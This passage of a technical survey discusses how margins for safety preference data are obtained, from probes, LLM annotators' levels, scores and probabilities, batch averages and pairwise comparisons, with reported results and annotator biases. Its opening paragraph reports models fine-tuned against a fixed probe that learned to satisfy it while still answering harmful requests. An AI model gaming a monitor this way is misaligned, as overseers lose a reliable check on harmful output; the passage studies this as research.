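Using a probe as a direct training target is riskier than using it to annotate a dataset. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* fine-tuned language models until a probe classified their activations as harmless. With a fixed probe, the models learned to meet this target completely while still answering harmful requests. Harmful answers became much less common only when the probe was updated throughout training. LEGEND avoids the direct version of this problem because it uses its direction to score existing responses, and the reward model does not receive the activations. A chatbot could still exploit whatever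 the reward model learns from the margins.

Even with updated probes, the models rarely refused. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas, and others produced broken text. These answers resemble the harmless but irrelevant ones that LEGEND's reward models selected. In both cases, the training signal measured only how harmful a response was, so a harmless but irrelevant answer scored as well as a clear refusal.

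## Asking a language model for a preference level

Developers who can't access a model's activations to read a margin from them can instead ask the model how much better the chosen response is. An LLM annotator is a large language model that labels preference pairs in place of a person. It can supply a margin by naming a preference level for the pair or by scoring each response separately. Developers can also compute a margin from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers.

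### Levels, scores and probabilities

Suppose a user asks how to pick the lock on a neighbour's front door. The chosen response warns that breaking in is a crime but describes the general technique. The rejected response is a complete guide with a list of tools. Both are unsafe, so a safe/unsafe label would not distinguish them. A prompt for a preference level could be as short as this:

> Here are a request and two responses to it. Response A is the safer one. How much safer is it than response B? Answer with one number: 3 = much safer, 2 = safer, 1 = slightly safer, 0 = about the same or unsure.

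If the annotator answers 2, the developer records a margin of 2, or whatever value they have chosen for that level.

The developer shows the annotator one response at a time and asks for a safety score from 1 (least safe) to 5. If the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected one 2, the margin is 1. This saves work when a dataset has many responses to each prompt, because one score per response gives a margin for every possible pair. But scores given in isolation can be inconsistent. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model rate films, wines and chatbot responses on qualities such as emotional depth. Having it compare two options at a time and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to its judgments consistently produced better ratings than asking it for a value for each option.

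The third method uses the probabilities that a language model computes for every possible next token before it writes a rating. The first two methods discard these probabilities, and the user normally sees only the token the model picks. For the lock-picking pair, the probabilities might be as follows.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 3.3 |
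| Rejected response | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |

The most likely ratings are still 3 and 2, but the means differ by 1.6 because the annotator also gave substantial probability to a 4 for the chosen response and a 1 for the rejected one. The same calculation works for levels. If the annotator gives "much safer" a probability of 0.2, "safer" 0.5 and "slightly safer" 0.3, the average level is 1.9.

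The rating probabilities also give the chance that the chosen response outscores the rejected one, a quantity that *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses to train a reward model. For each rating, one multiplies the probability that the chosen response gets it by the probability that the rejected response gets a lower one, then adds up the results:

0.1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.89.

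This number could serve as a soft label, but it would make a poor margin. It would be 1 whether the annotator were certain that the two responses deserved 3 and 2 or certain that they deserved 5 and 1, although the difference in means would be 1 in the first case and 4 in the second.

### GPT-4's levels for HH-RLHF

Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) tested the first method in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*. Bowen Qin and Duanyu Feng also worked on LEGEND. The three researchers had GPT-4 sort part of HH-RLHF into four levels: "distinctly superior", "more effective", "slightly better" and "negligibly better / unsure". They then trained a reward model with the margin loss, using these levels as margins. The table shows accuracy in percent.

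| Training | Pairs that GPT-4 annotated | HH-RLHF test set |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 64.26 | 60.77 |
| Margins from GPT-4's levels | 65.56 | 61.68 |

The gains of 1.3 and 0.9 points are a little larger than the half point Meta got from human margins, but they come from a single run of a weak reward model. A Llama 7B reward model in the same paper reached 71.68% on the HH-RLHF test set without any margin. With roughly 8,500 test pairs, each accuracy on that set has a standard error of about 0.5 points. Qin and colleagues don't report how many pairs GPT-4 labelled or what margin they assigned to each level, so others cannot reproduce the experiment exactly. They also don't make clear whether they kept the annotated pairs in the first column out of training.

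The four levels also don't let GPT-4 disagree with the recorded choice. If a rater mistakenly chose lock-picking instructions over a refusal, the best available answer is "negligibly better / unsure", and the pair still trains the reward model in the wrong direction. Hiding which response the rater chose and offering levels in both directions, as Nvidia did with its human annotators, would let GPT-4 contradict the recorded choice and so flag a possible labelling error.

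GPT-4's labels were spread across all four levels, whereas the reward gaps of models trained without margins clustered around zero. Qin and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward models lacked confidence. This is weak evidence, because reward gaps have no fixed scale and can cluster near zero even when the model orders most pairs correctly.

### The batch average as a margin

Qin and colleagues then proposed a margin that needs no annotator at all. During training, a reward model processes a batch of pairs, 128 in their case, before each update to its weights. They calculate the average reward gap in the batch, μ, and use it as the margin for every pair whose own gap is below average:

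loss = −log σ(reward gap − μ) if the reward gap is below μ

loss = −log σ(reward gap) otherwise.

Suppose a batch contains four pairs, with reward gaps of −1, 0, 2 and 3. The average gap is 1, so the first two pairs get a margin of 1 and the others get none. The last two columns show how strongly training pushes each pair's scores apart.

| Pair | Reward gap | Margin | Plain loss | Batch-average margin |
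|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic gas instructions chosen over a refusal by mistake | −1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| Courteous refusal chosen over a lecturing one | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.731 |
| General lock-picking advice chosen over a full guide | 2 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.119 |
| Refusal chosen over toxic gas instructions | 3 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.047 |

This margin depends on what the reward model has yet to learn, not on how much better the chosen response is. The pair with the largest difference in safety gets no margin, while the two equally safe refusals and the mislabelled pair get the full amount. An ensemble would probably have given the mislabelled pair a negative margin. The formula seems likely to increase the influence of wrong labels, because they tend to produce below-average gaps, although Qin and colleagues expect their method to reduce the influence of noisy labels.

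The margin also rises during training. However far apart the scores move, some pairs are always below the average, and training pushes each of them with a strength above 0.5. Qin and colleagues made only one pass over the data, which limits the rise.

Anyone implementing the method must also decide whether to treat μ as a constant. Because μ depends on the reward model's scores, a program that differentiates the formula as written would also adjust the model's weights to lower μ. In the example, the net push on the first two pairs would then fall to 0.478 and 0.328, weaker than with no margin, and training would narrow the score gap in each of the other two pairs. Qin and colleagues want to leave pairs above the average unaffected, which implies treating μ as a constant.

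They tested the method with five reward models on six datasets of human preferences. The table gives accuracy on HH-RLHF in percent and the average gain across all six datasets in points.

| Reward model | HH-RLHF, no margin | HH-RLHF, batch average | Average gain, six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 58.92 | 65.23 | 2.1 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 69.42 | 69.96 | 0.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 67.59 | 68.48 | 0.9 |
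| Pythia 2.8B | 68.40 | 68.71 | 1.1 |
| Llama 7B | 71.68 | 71.95 | 0.4 |

Accuracy rose in all 30 comparisons, by one point on average. Many of the gains are tiny, but their consistency is hard to attribute to chance. The largest, 6.31 points for Pythia 410M on HH-RLHF, is probably due more to the small model having barely learned the task in one pass than to the method. Llama 7B gained least, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may level off as models grow.

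They also used the reward models for best-of-n sampling, with up to 256 candidates. With the smaller of two chatbots, every reward model's picks beat the baseline in more than half of comparisons. But the win rate peaked at 64 candidates for Pythia 410M and at only 8 for Pythia 2.8B, then levelled off or fell slightly.

As with LEGEND, part of the gain from GPT-4's levels could come from giving pairs any positive margin. GPT-4's levels raised HH-RLHF accuracy by 0.9 points. The batch average raised it by 0.3 to 0.9 points in the four larger reward models, even though it contains no information about how much better any particular response is. Qin and colleagues did not test this possibility with a shuffled-level control.

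### Two datasets labelled by GPT-4 and GPT-4o

UltraFeedback is the best-known dataset of LLM scores. For each of about 64,000 prompts, GPT-4 rated four responses on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. UltraFeedback subtracts these scores to get margins for its reward model. None of the four ratings measures harmlessness, so the margins reflect general preference. A developer would need a different rating scale for a safety dataset.

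Wang and colleagues point out in their HelpSteer3 paper that a dataset like UltraFeedback can only be as good as its annotator, and that GPT-4 got 86.0% of RewardBench pairs right, well below the best reward models trained on human labels. GPT-4 also favours its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. Developers can reduce this bias by choosing an annotator from a different family than the models that wrote the responses. OpenAI's terms of use may also restrict commercial use of GPT-4's labels.

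Yang, Qu and Tan (2024), in *INF Outcome Reward Model*, applied the first method to every pair in INF-ORM-Preference, a dataset of about 80,000. They had GPT-4o judge whether each chosen answer was slightly better, better or much better than the rejected one, and recorded the judgement as a magnitude of 1, 2 or 3. They used the magnitudes as weights in the scaled loss, not as margins.

They later changed the magnitudes to 1, 3 and 10 and report better performance, but give no figures. Afsharrad and colleagues' complaint about hand-picked numbers applies here, since nothing in GPT-4o's answers implies that "much better" should count ten times as much as "slightly better". The change also makes confident errors more harmful. If GPT-4o marks a mislabelled pair as "much better" when its reward gap is −1, the gradient in the wrong direction is 7.3, compared with 2.2 at a magnitude of 3. Using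 the same numbers in the margin loss would be a mistake, because a margin of 10 would require a very large reward gap.

The finished reward model, built on Llama 3.1 70B, led the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024 with 95.1%, against 94.3% for the runner-up. Its safety score was 93.6%. But the team had also enlarged the layer that produces the score and averaged the weights of two trained models. Those two models scored 94.3% and 94.4%, so most of the lead came from averaging. The page has no comparison with the plain loss, so it is unknown how much GPT-4o's magnitudes contributed.

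### Ties and crowded scales

An LLM annotator may give the same high score to most of the acceptable responses, so subtracting one score from the other produces a margin of 0 for many pairs. This is correct for two equally safe refusals, but in other pairs it hides a real difference.

The number of ties roughly indicates how often this happens. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o score each response in RewardBench from 1 to 9. In 17% of pairs, both responses had the same most likely score. With a scale from 1 to 99, the share rose to 20%. This may be because GPT-4o uses only a few of the 99 numbers, such as multiples of ten, but the paper does not test this explanation.

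The better remedy is to average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Among pairs that tied on the 1 to 9 scale, the response with the higher mean was the preferred one 72% of the time, so GPT-4o's probabilities contained information that its written scores did not. *TrustJudge* (2025) explains that keeping only the most likely rating maps very different distributions to the same number. Wang, Zhang and Choi found the mean more accurate than the most likely answer in 92 of 120 cases across several models, prompts and datasets. The table shows percentage accuracy on RewardBench's safety category when the model scored one response at a time.

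| Annotator | Rating only, most likely score | Rating only, mean | Reasoning first, most likely score | Reasoning first, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.5 | 89.7 | 89.3 | 90.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.2 | 80.8 | 76.2 | 73.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.7 | 79.6 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 73.4 | 76.6 | 65.9 | 65.7 |

When the model gave only a rating, the mean was 1.2 to 3.9 points more accurate. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, using the mean improved accuracy only for GPT-4o and lowered it by 3.2 points for Llama. Reasoning narrows the distribution of ratings, probably because the rating follows the single line of argument the model has written. For GPT-4o, the average standard deviation was less than half as large with reasoning as without. Asking for the rating alone is therefore better for developers who want a graded margin from a model like these. If a provider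 does not release token probabilities, developers can approximate the mean by asking several times and averaging the ratings.

These models are now old, but *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that scores calculated from the whole rating distribution usually beat single ratings. The best range for the scale varied with the model and the dataset. The paper's method combines the rating distributions of several models, weighting each model differently for each response. Across 16 combinations of task and models, its rank correlation with the reference ratings averaged only 0.039 higher than the strongest single model's.

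Higher accuracy shows that the mean picks the better response more often, but not that a difference of 2 between means reflects a stronger human preference than a difference of 1.

### Models that return only probabilities

Some recent models, called typed decision models, make the third method simpler. They take a question with a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each answer, without writing any text. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight of these models on everyday requests and on questions in mathematics and science. The models cost far less per judgment than ordinary language models, and six of the eight almost never changed their answer when asked again.

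A developer could convert a model's probability p that the chosen response is better into a reward gap using log(p / (1 − p)), which gives 1.4 for a probability of 0.8 and 2.2 for 0.9. Any error in p carries over to the gap. On everyday requests, confidence and accuracy differed by about 7 percentage points in the best-calibrated models, but Solar Decide averaged 90% confidence and was right only 67% of the time. Like any soft label, even a well-calibrated p measures certainty, not how much safer the chosen response is.

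Margins are also more susceptible to bias than simple choices. Lukassen and colleagues added irrelevant cues to the prompts, such as a fake citation or a claim that most people preferred one response. With several of these cues, a typical model kept its verdict but changed its probability by more than 0.1 on 19% to 24% of prompts. Each of these shifts would change a margin but not a label that records only the winner.

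### Order and length

Most of the evidence on bias comes from tests of LLM judges, which are models that evaluate responses. The best-known bias is a preference for whichever response comes first, or second, in the prompt. It has almost disappeared from current general-purpose models. Lukassen and colleagues measured how many more verdicts changed when they swapped the two responses than when they repeated the same prompt. The difference was at most 6 in 100 verdicts for each of five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 37 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. All eight typed decision models still had the bias.

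The standard remedy for position bias is to ask in both orders and average the answers. If the annotator rates response A 2 levels safer in one order and 1 level less safe in the other, the margin for A is 0.5. Averaging the two probabilities removed the bias by construction and changed the typed decision models' accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. But asking in both orders doubles the number of requests and does not always help. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), swapping positions lowered the accuracy of three models by 6.5 to 11.1 points on LLMBar, a benchmark with deliberately misleading pairs. The method of combining contradictory verdicts may matter, since treating them all as ties discards more information than averaging probabilities.

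Studies disagree about whether judge models prefer longer responses. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), 21 judges showed almost no preference for longer responses on a general chat benchmark. *Judging the Judges* found that Llama and two other models favoured responses padded with filler, while Claude favoured the shorter versions and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All five models correctly preferred a complete response to a truncated one. In a 2026 study by Lukassen and colleagues, all five judges penalised padding, even when it was in the better response.

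The direction of the length bias evidently depends on the model and on what makes a response longer. The bias matters for safety pairs because a refusal is often two sentences long, while a harmful answer may fill a page. A developer can check an annotator for it by padding some responses without changing their meaning and comparing the margins before and after.

### Apologies and tone

Apologies are a more serious problem for safety margins, because language models often apologise when they refuse. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judges with responses to 576 safety-related prompts. It paired each response with a copy that began with an apology, such as a statement that the chatbot could not answer. The copy was otherwise identical and kept any harmful content, such as a conspiracy theory, so a good judge would have called every pair a tie.

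When the judges compared two copies of the same response, one with an added apology, the apologetic copy's wins minus losses came to 97% of comparisons for GPT-4 Turbo, 83% for GPT-4o and 67% for Claude 3 Haiku. Command R more often chose the copy without the apology (−49%), and Command R Plus was almost unaffected. The apology had less effect when the judges compared responses from two different models, where it changed a model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points. A harmful response that opens with "I'm sorry" could therefore be judged nearly as safe as a real refusal, and the pair would get too small a margin.

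One remedy is a jury of several models. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant got the best results from a jury of three whose biases partly cancelled out, but apologies and the order of the responses still affected its judgments. They also suggest replacing broad questions about safety with specific ones, such as whether a response contains misinformation. For the lock-picking pair, the developer could ask whether each response names the tools and whether it gives the steps in order, then count the yes answers. The developer could also delete opening apologies before the annotator reads the responses.

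Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may have improved. The closest test of current models, by Lukassen and colleagues, used responses that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone for an earlier benchmark, CALM. These rewrites still changed the verdicts of the 2026 judges. The accuracy of typical typed decision models fell from 99% to 42% when the better response had such a tone. The rewrites may also have made the responses less clear, so tone may not explain the whole effect. Most biases mainly affect close calls, which a developer can catch by sending uncertain pairs to a second annotator. That check would miss the effect of emotional tone, which changed confident verdicts as well.

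### Whose definition of safety

A developer may want margins that follow a particular safety policy. A medical chatbot, for example, has to discuss drug doses that a children's tutor should not. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested whether 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, adapt to such policies. In most of the tests, the judges decided whether a user's request was safe, but the results were similar when they judged responses.

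The judges were about equally accurate with and without a standard safety policy in the prompt, which suggests that they were mostly applying what they had learned in training. Alloula and colleagues then changed the policy. Under one version, all mentions of self-harm were safe and all mentions of sexual content were unsafe. Under another, any mention of a sensitive topic was unsafe. The judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts on a multilingual set of prompts, but they changed only about 5%.

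When Alloula and colleagues removed the word "safety" and called the same categories class 1 and class 2, the judges adapted more than twice as well, though still imperfectly. This suggests defining each margin level by what the responses contain. For example, the prompt could define level 3 as "B gives usable steps and A does not", without using the word "safer". Alloula and colleagues warn that a more adaptable judge is also easier to mislead with wrong information.

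Judges can learn new facts more easily than new rules. Short explanations of recent slang and events raised the judges' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 0.06 on prompts that contained such slang or references to those events. Developers can therefore improve the labels for data that contains coded language by adding a glossary to the judge's prompt.

In specialised areas, a model may lack the necessary judgment altogether. *aipsy-judge* (2026) reports that none of three leading models could reliably grade safety in mental-health conversations on its own. Its remedy is a smaller judge trained on labels that a psychologist corrected. This judge reflects the psychologist's view of safety, including any errors.

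### Refusing to grade

A language model may also refuse to annotate harmful text. It is unclear how often current models do this on safety datasets. Lukassen and colleagues report that refusals and other failed answers were rare, but they used everyday requests and schoolbook questions, not descriptions of violence or abuse.

Even a few refusals by the annotator model could distort a safety dataset, because it would probably refuse to judge the most harmful responses. If the developer's program records a missing answer as 0, the pairs that should have the largest margins get a margin of 0. Leaving those pairs out would remove the clearest examples of what the reward model should learn to reject. The developer should record refusals separately and send those pairs to another model or to a person. Treating a refusal as a sign of a large margin would be risky, because the annotator may also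 refuse when both responses are equally harmful.

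## Asking a language model which of two preferences is stronger

Chittepu and colleagues show an LLM annotator two preference pairs, each with its own prompt, and ask which has the larger difference between its chosen and rejected responses. During training, the reward gap of the weaker pair becomes the margin for the stronger one. An annotator that grades pairs one at a time has to apply the same standard across thousands of separate requests, and the developer still has to turn its grades into margins.

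In principle, enough of these comparisons would determine the margins. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that, under reasonable assumptions, the order of the differences between rewards is enough to recover the rewards, apart from a choice of zero point and unit. People can make these comparisons too. In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had labellers say which of two pairs was easier to tell apart and then choose the better option only in that pair.

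### The weaker pair as a margin

The loss is the margin loss, with a margin that the model supplies itself:

loss = −log σ(reward gap of the stronger pair − m)

m = reward gap of the weaker pair, treated as a constant.

The margin is always in the model's own reward units, so nobody has to decide how many points "much safer" is worth. Chittepu and colleagues define this loss for both a reward model and DPO, but they trained only DPO models, where the reward gap is implicit.

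Treating m as a constant means training adjusts only the stronger pair's scores. If the gradient also flowed through the margin, the model could lower its loss by shrinking the weaker pair's gap. Nothing would stop that gap from falling below zero, and the model would end up preferring the rejected response in the weaker pair. Kaufmann and colleagues instead let both gaps move, but prevent this reversal by adding a fixed zero to each ranking and requiring every pair's gap to rank above it.

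Two more safeguards keep the margin stable. Because the margin depends on the model, wider gaps produce larger margins, which widen the gaps further. Chittepu and colleagues found that the loss fluctuated rapidly and could explode, so they clip the margin to between 0 and 10. They also compute it with a slowly updated copy of the model. After each training step, the copy's weights become 99% of their old values plus 1% of the current model's, so a sudden change in the model has little immediate effect on the margins.

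An annotator asked about safety should say that the preference in the earlier toxic gas pair is stronger than the preference between the courteous and lecturing refusals. The table shows what happens for four possible reward gaps between the two refusals when the model's current gap on the toxic gas pair is 1.

| Gap between the two refusals, in the slow copy | Margin after clipping | Loss | Push on the toxic gas pair |
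|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 14 | 10 | 9.000 | 1.000 |

In the first row, the copy scores the lecture above the courteous refusal. Without clipping, the margin would be −1, and this mistake about tone would reduce the push on the toxic gas pair to 0.119. In the third row, the copy's scores for the two refusals are further apart than the model's scores for refusing and helping. This contradicts the annotator's judgment, and training pushes hard to correct it.

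This comparison does not train the model on the two refusals. They contribute to training only when they are the stronger pair in another comparison.

### Random and iterative sampling

A dataset of 60,000 preference pairs allows 1.8 billion comparisons between pairs. Chittepu and colleagues used 120,000, two per pair, and tried two ways of choosing them.

Random sampling means drawing two pairs at random and asking the language model which preference is stronger. Each pair is in four comparisons on average, so a pair stronger than 90% of the others is the stronger one about 3.6 times, and a pair stronger than only 10% of them about 0.4 times. If the draws are independent, roughly a quarter of the pairs are never the stronger one and so never directly train the model being trained. As Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge, random sampling therefore adds a margin and also gives strong pairs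 extra weight, as the scaled loss does.

Iterative sampling matches every pair with two weaker pairs, so each pair trains the model equally often. This is easy when scores already exist, but an annotator may need many comparisons to find the weaker pairs. For a pair stronger than only 5% of the others, finding two would take about 40 random comparisons.

### Labels from existing scores

For their main experiment, Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback. They used the dataset's score differences to decide which of two pairs had the stronger preference, then discarded the scores. For comparison, they trained models with no margin, a margin of 1 for every pair, the score difference as the margin, and the scaled loss.

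In the table, accuracy is the share of held-out UltraFeedback pairs for which the model's implicit reward gap is positive. Win rate is the share of prompts for which UltraRM, a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, scores the model's response above plain DPO's. All figures are percentages averaged over six runs.

| Training | Accuracy | RewardBench overall | RewardBench safety | Win rate over plain DPO |
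|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.15 | 75.46 | 71.49 | – |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 71.18 | 75.78 | 71.19 | 54.9 |
| Score difference as margin | 71.85 | 77.45 | 75.70 | 61.3 |
| Scaled loss | 72.05 | 77.13 | 75.47 | 53.7 |
| Comparisons, iterative sampling | 79.97 | 76.73 | 81.28 | 57.8 |
| Comparisons, random sampling | 71.09 | 78.87 | 81.94 | 62.4 |

The constant margin serves as a control, which the experiments on LEGEND and on GPT-4's levels lacked. It raised the win rate to 54.9%, so part of the improvement in the chatbot's responses comes from having any positive margin. It did not improve safety, whereas score margins improved it by about 4 points and both kinds of comparison by about 10.

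Chittepu and colleagues take the safety scores as a sign that their method is useful for safety alignment in particular. The gain is large, and it also appeared in a single run with Llama 3.1 8B, whose safety score rose from 57.03 to 68.51 with random sampling and 72.03 with iterative sampling. But UltraFeedback has no harmlessness ratings, so the comparisons did not indicate which responses were dangerous. Nvidia saw a similar gain with the margin loss, though it mostly disappeared when training started from a better model.

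Random sampling's win rate is only 1.1 points higher than that of score margins, about the size of the uncertainty on each figure. Random sampling also led by 64.3% to 62.8% under a second reward model that had not trained on UltraFeedback, and by 14.2% to 12.4% in length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Comparisons therefore seem to work at least as well as the scores they are based on.

### Better rankings, worse responses

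Iterative sampling raised accuracy by almost 9 points over plain DPO but produced a weaker chatbot than random sampling. Chittepu and colleagues traced this mismatch to iterative sampling's higher accuracy on pairs with small score differences and lower accuracy on pairs with large ones. They suggest that the model overfits to weak, noisy preferences at the expense of the strong ones that matter most when it writes responses.

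They also offer a mathematical bound on a classifier's errors with new data as intuition. One term in the bound grows with

√(1/m₁² + 1/m₂² + … + 1/mₙ²),

where each m is one pair's margin. A pair with a margin of 0.1 adds 100 to the sum and a pair with a margin of 2 adds only 0.25, so iterative sampling, with its many small margins, has a weaker guarantee. The researchers caution that their method violates the bound's assumptions. The bound is also a poor guide here because the term becomes infinite as margins approach zero, yet plain DPO, which has no margins, was as accurate as random sampling.

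Other research on DPO suggests a more general reason for the trade-off, which is that accuracy tests a model on responses someone else wrote, while win rate depends on what the model writes itself. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often a model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This measure rose with win rate early in training, but the two moved in opposite directions once the model had drifted far from its starting version. Their measure differs from Chittepu and colleagues' accuracy, which compares each probability with the starting model's. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) also shows that a model with a lower DPO loss can have a lower win rate.

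The better choice for a safety dataset depends on how the dataset will be used. Accuracy on close pairs helps a reward model that only has to sort existing responses, but for a chatbot that must refuse dangerous requests, labeling the clear pairs correctly comes first.

### GPT-4.1 as the annotator

To test the method without existing scores, Chittepu and colleagues sampled 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, matched them at random and had GPT-4.1 make two comparisons per pair. The prompt describes a stronger preference as one in which the chosen response is clearly better than the other. It includes one worked example and an instruction to ignore length and presentation order. GPT-4.1 answers A, B or C, where C means a tie or no clear answer, and then adds a short explanation.

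GPT-4.1 labeled 7.9% of the comparisons as ties, and the researchers dropped them. On the rest, its labels matched the order of the UltraFeedback score differences 75.4% of the time. Those scores also came from a language model, so the match rate measures consistency between two automatic annotators.

| Training on 5,000 pairs | Accuracy | RewardBench overall | RewardBench safety | Win rate over plain DPO |
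|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 62.84 | 73.05 | 64.05 | – |
| Margin of 1 for every pair | 61.48 | 73.49 | 63.67 | 53.1 |
| Score difference as margin | 61.33 | 73.77 | 63.74 | 56.9 |
| Scaled loss | 64.02 | 73.51 | 64.89 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4.1's comparisons | 62.98 | 73.57 | 62.48 | 62.2 |

GPT-4.1's comparisons barely changed accuracy, but they gave the best win rate by more than 5 points, far more than the uncertainty in either figure. On AlpacaEval 2, their lead over score margins was only 0.7 points and could be due to chance.

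The safety score fell by 1.6 points, whereas it rose by 10 in the larger experiment. The small dataset is more likely to be the main cause than GPT-4.1's labels, because score margins also stopped helping safety with 5,000 pairs, going from a gain of 4.2 points to a loss of 0.3. But Chittepu and colleagues report no safety scores for score-based comparisons on a dataset this small, so the effects of dataset size and annotator can't be separated.

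The win rate is also confounded by the amount of training. The model trained with GPT-4.1's labels received about 1.8 times as many updates as the others, because each pair gave two comparisons, minus the ties. The researchers checked for this on the full dataset by training the other models for a second pass. The win rate rose to 57.6% for the constant margin and 59.5% for the scaled loss but fell to 56.1% for score margins, all below the 62.4% for random sampling. They did not repeat the check on the 5,000 pairs, where a single pass is more likely to leave a model undertrained.

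A separate experiment with 7,500 pairs and score-based labels suggests that the number of comparisons per pair matters. The table shows the results, in percent, for different numbers of comparisons.

| Comparisons per pair | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, random sampling | 57 | 71 | 77 | 77 | 72 |
| Win rate, iterative sampling | 55 | 68 | 77 | 75 | 69 |
| Accuracy, random sampling | 67 | 66 | 66 | 65 | 66 |
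| Accuracy, iterative sampling | 67 | 67 | 65 | 64 | 63 |

On the same 7,500 pairs, score margins gave a win rate of 60% and an accuracy of 65%. With one comparison per pair, every method makes the same number of updates, and random sampling has the lower win rate. It leads only when it trains for longer. Chittepu and colleagues attribute the initial rise to better margin estimates and the later decline to overfitting, but longer training could also cause the rise. A fair test would train with score margins for two, four and eight passes over the same pairs.

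### Training on uninformative labels

Chittepu and colleagues also reversed some of the score-based labels at random. With half of them reversed, the labels contain no information about which preference is stronger. Win rates and the correlation between reward gaps and score differences fell for both sampling methods, so the labels do help on these measures. But the accuracy of iterative sampling rose slightly, so its accuracy gain of almost 9 points cannot depend on knowing which preferences are stronger. The researchers concede that this gain may come mainly from the sampling.

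The way iterative sampling picks partners may explain the rise. It matches every pair with weaker ones, so the weakest pairs appear in the most comparisons. When a label is reversed, the model trains on the weaker pair instead of the stronger one. More reversals therefore mean more training on close pairs, where iterative sampling had gained its accuracy.

In a second test, the researchers made reversals more likely when two pairs were similar in strength:

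P(correct label) = σ(difference in strength / τ).

If one pair's responses differ by 3 points and another's by 1, the preferences differ in strength by 2, and the label is correct 88% of the time at τ = 1 but 53% at τ = 16. Between these two settings, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.3% with iterative sampling and from 67.2% to 69.5% with random sampling. Random sampling's win rate rose from 56% to 59%.

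Most of the benefit in these results probably did not depend on the labels, although Chittepu and colleagues interpret them as evidence of robustness to annotator noise. With almost random labels, random sampling beat plain DPO on 59% of prompts, close to the 57.6% that a constant margin reached after two passes. Correct labels raised random sampling's win rate to 62.4%. By this estimate, about a quarter of the gain over plain DPO came from knowing which pair was stronger, although the noise tests have no error bars.

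Kaufmann and colleagues ran a similar control on separate reward models, using 30 runs and a dataset called MultiPref in which four people judged each pair. Randomly ranking the pairs by strength raised accuracy on held-out MultiPref pairs from 70.9% to 72.2%, compared with an ordinary reward model trained for equally long. But random ranking lowered the score on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, from 52.6% to 47.7%. These results suggest that accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset is a poor test of whether strength labels are good.

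On RewardBench 2, ranking pairs by how strongly the four annotators agreed raised the score by 3.0 points, mainly in safety, mathematics and questions with several equally good answers. Ranking them by how strong a single annotator said the preference was raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Kaufmann and colleagues also found that rankings of two pairs were much less affected by noise than rankings of about five. This favours asking an LLM annotator about two pairs at a time, since GPT-4.1 disagreed with the scores on a quarter of its comparisons.

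### Using comparisons on a safety dataset

None of these studies trained a reward model on safety pairs with an LLM's comparisons, so a developer who does this is extrapolating. The accuracy results are the least likely to carry over, because the implicit rewards of DPO models are generally worse than those of dedicated reward models. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found a consistent gap between the two. On the benchmark in *RMGAP* (2026), a DPO model with 8 billion parameters ordered 55% of pairs correctly, compared with 68% for a reward model of the same size, though their training data also differed.

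The annotator's prompt would also have to change. GPT-4.1 judged overall quality, and the worked example in its prompt contrasts a poem about dogs with an off-topic one about cats. A prompt for safety data should instruct the annotator to pick the pair that differs more in safety, and it should include examples from several kinds of harm. The annotator would still have to decide whether a refusal and a racist joke differ more in safety than a refusal and a phishing email. A written policy could settle such cases, but current models only partly adapt to changed policies.

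Close pairs need separate treatment. Almost half of Meta's safety pairs had two safe responses. Most of these would be the weaker pair in nearly every comparison, so under random sampling the reward model would learn little from them about tone or helpfulness. Adding the plain loss for every pair would keep them in training. Kaufmann and colleagues' loss already does something similar by requiring every pair's gap to rank above zero.

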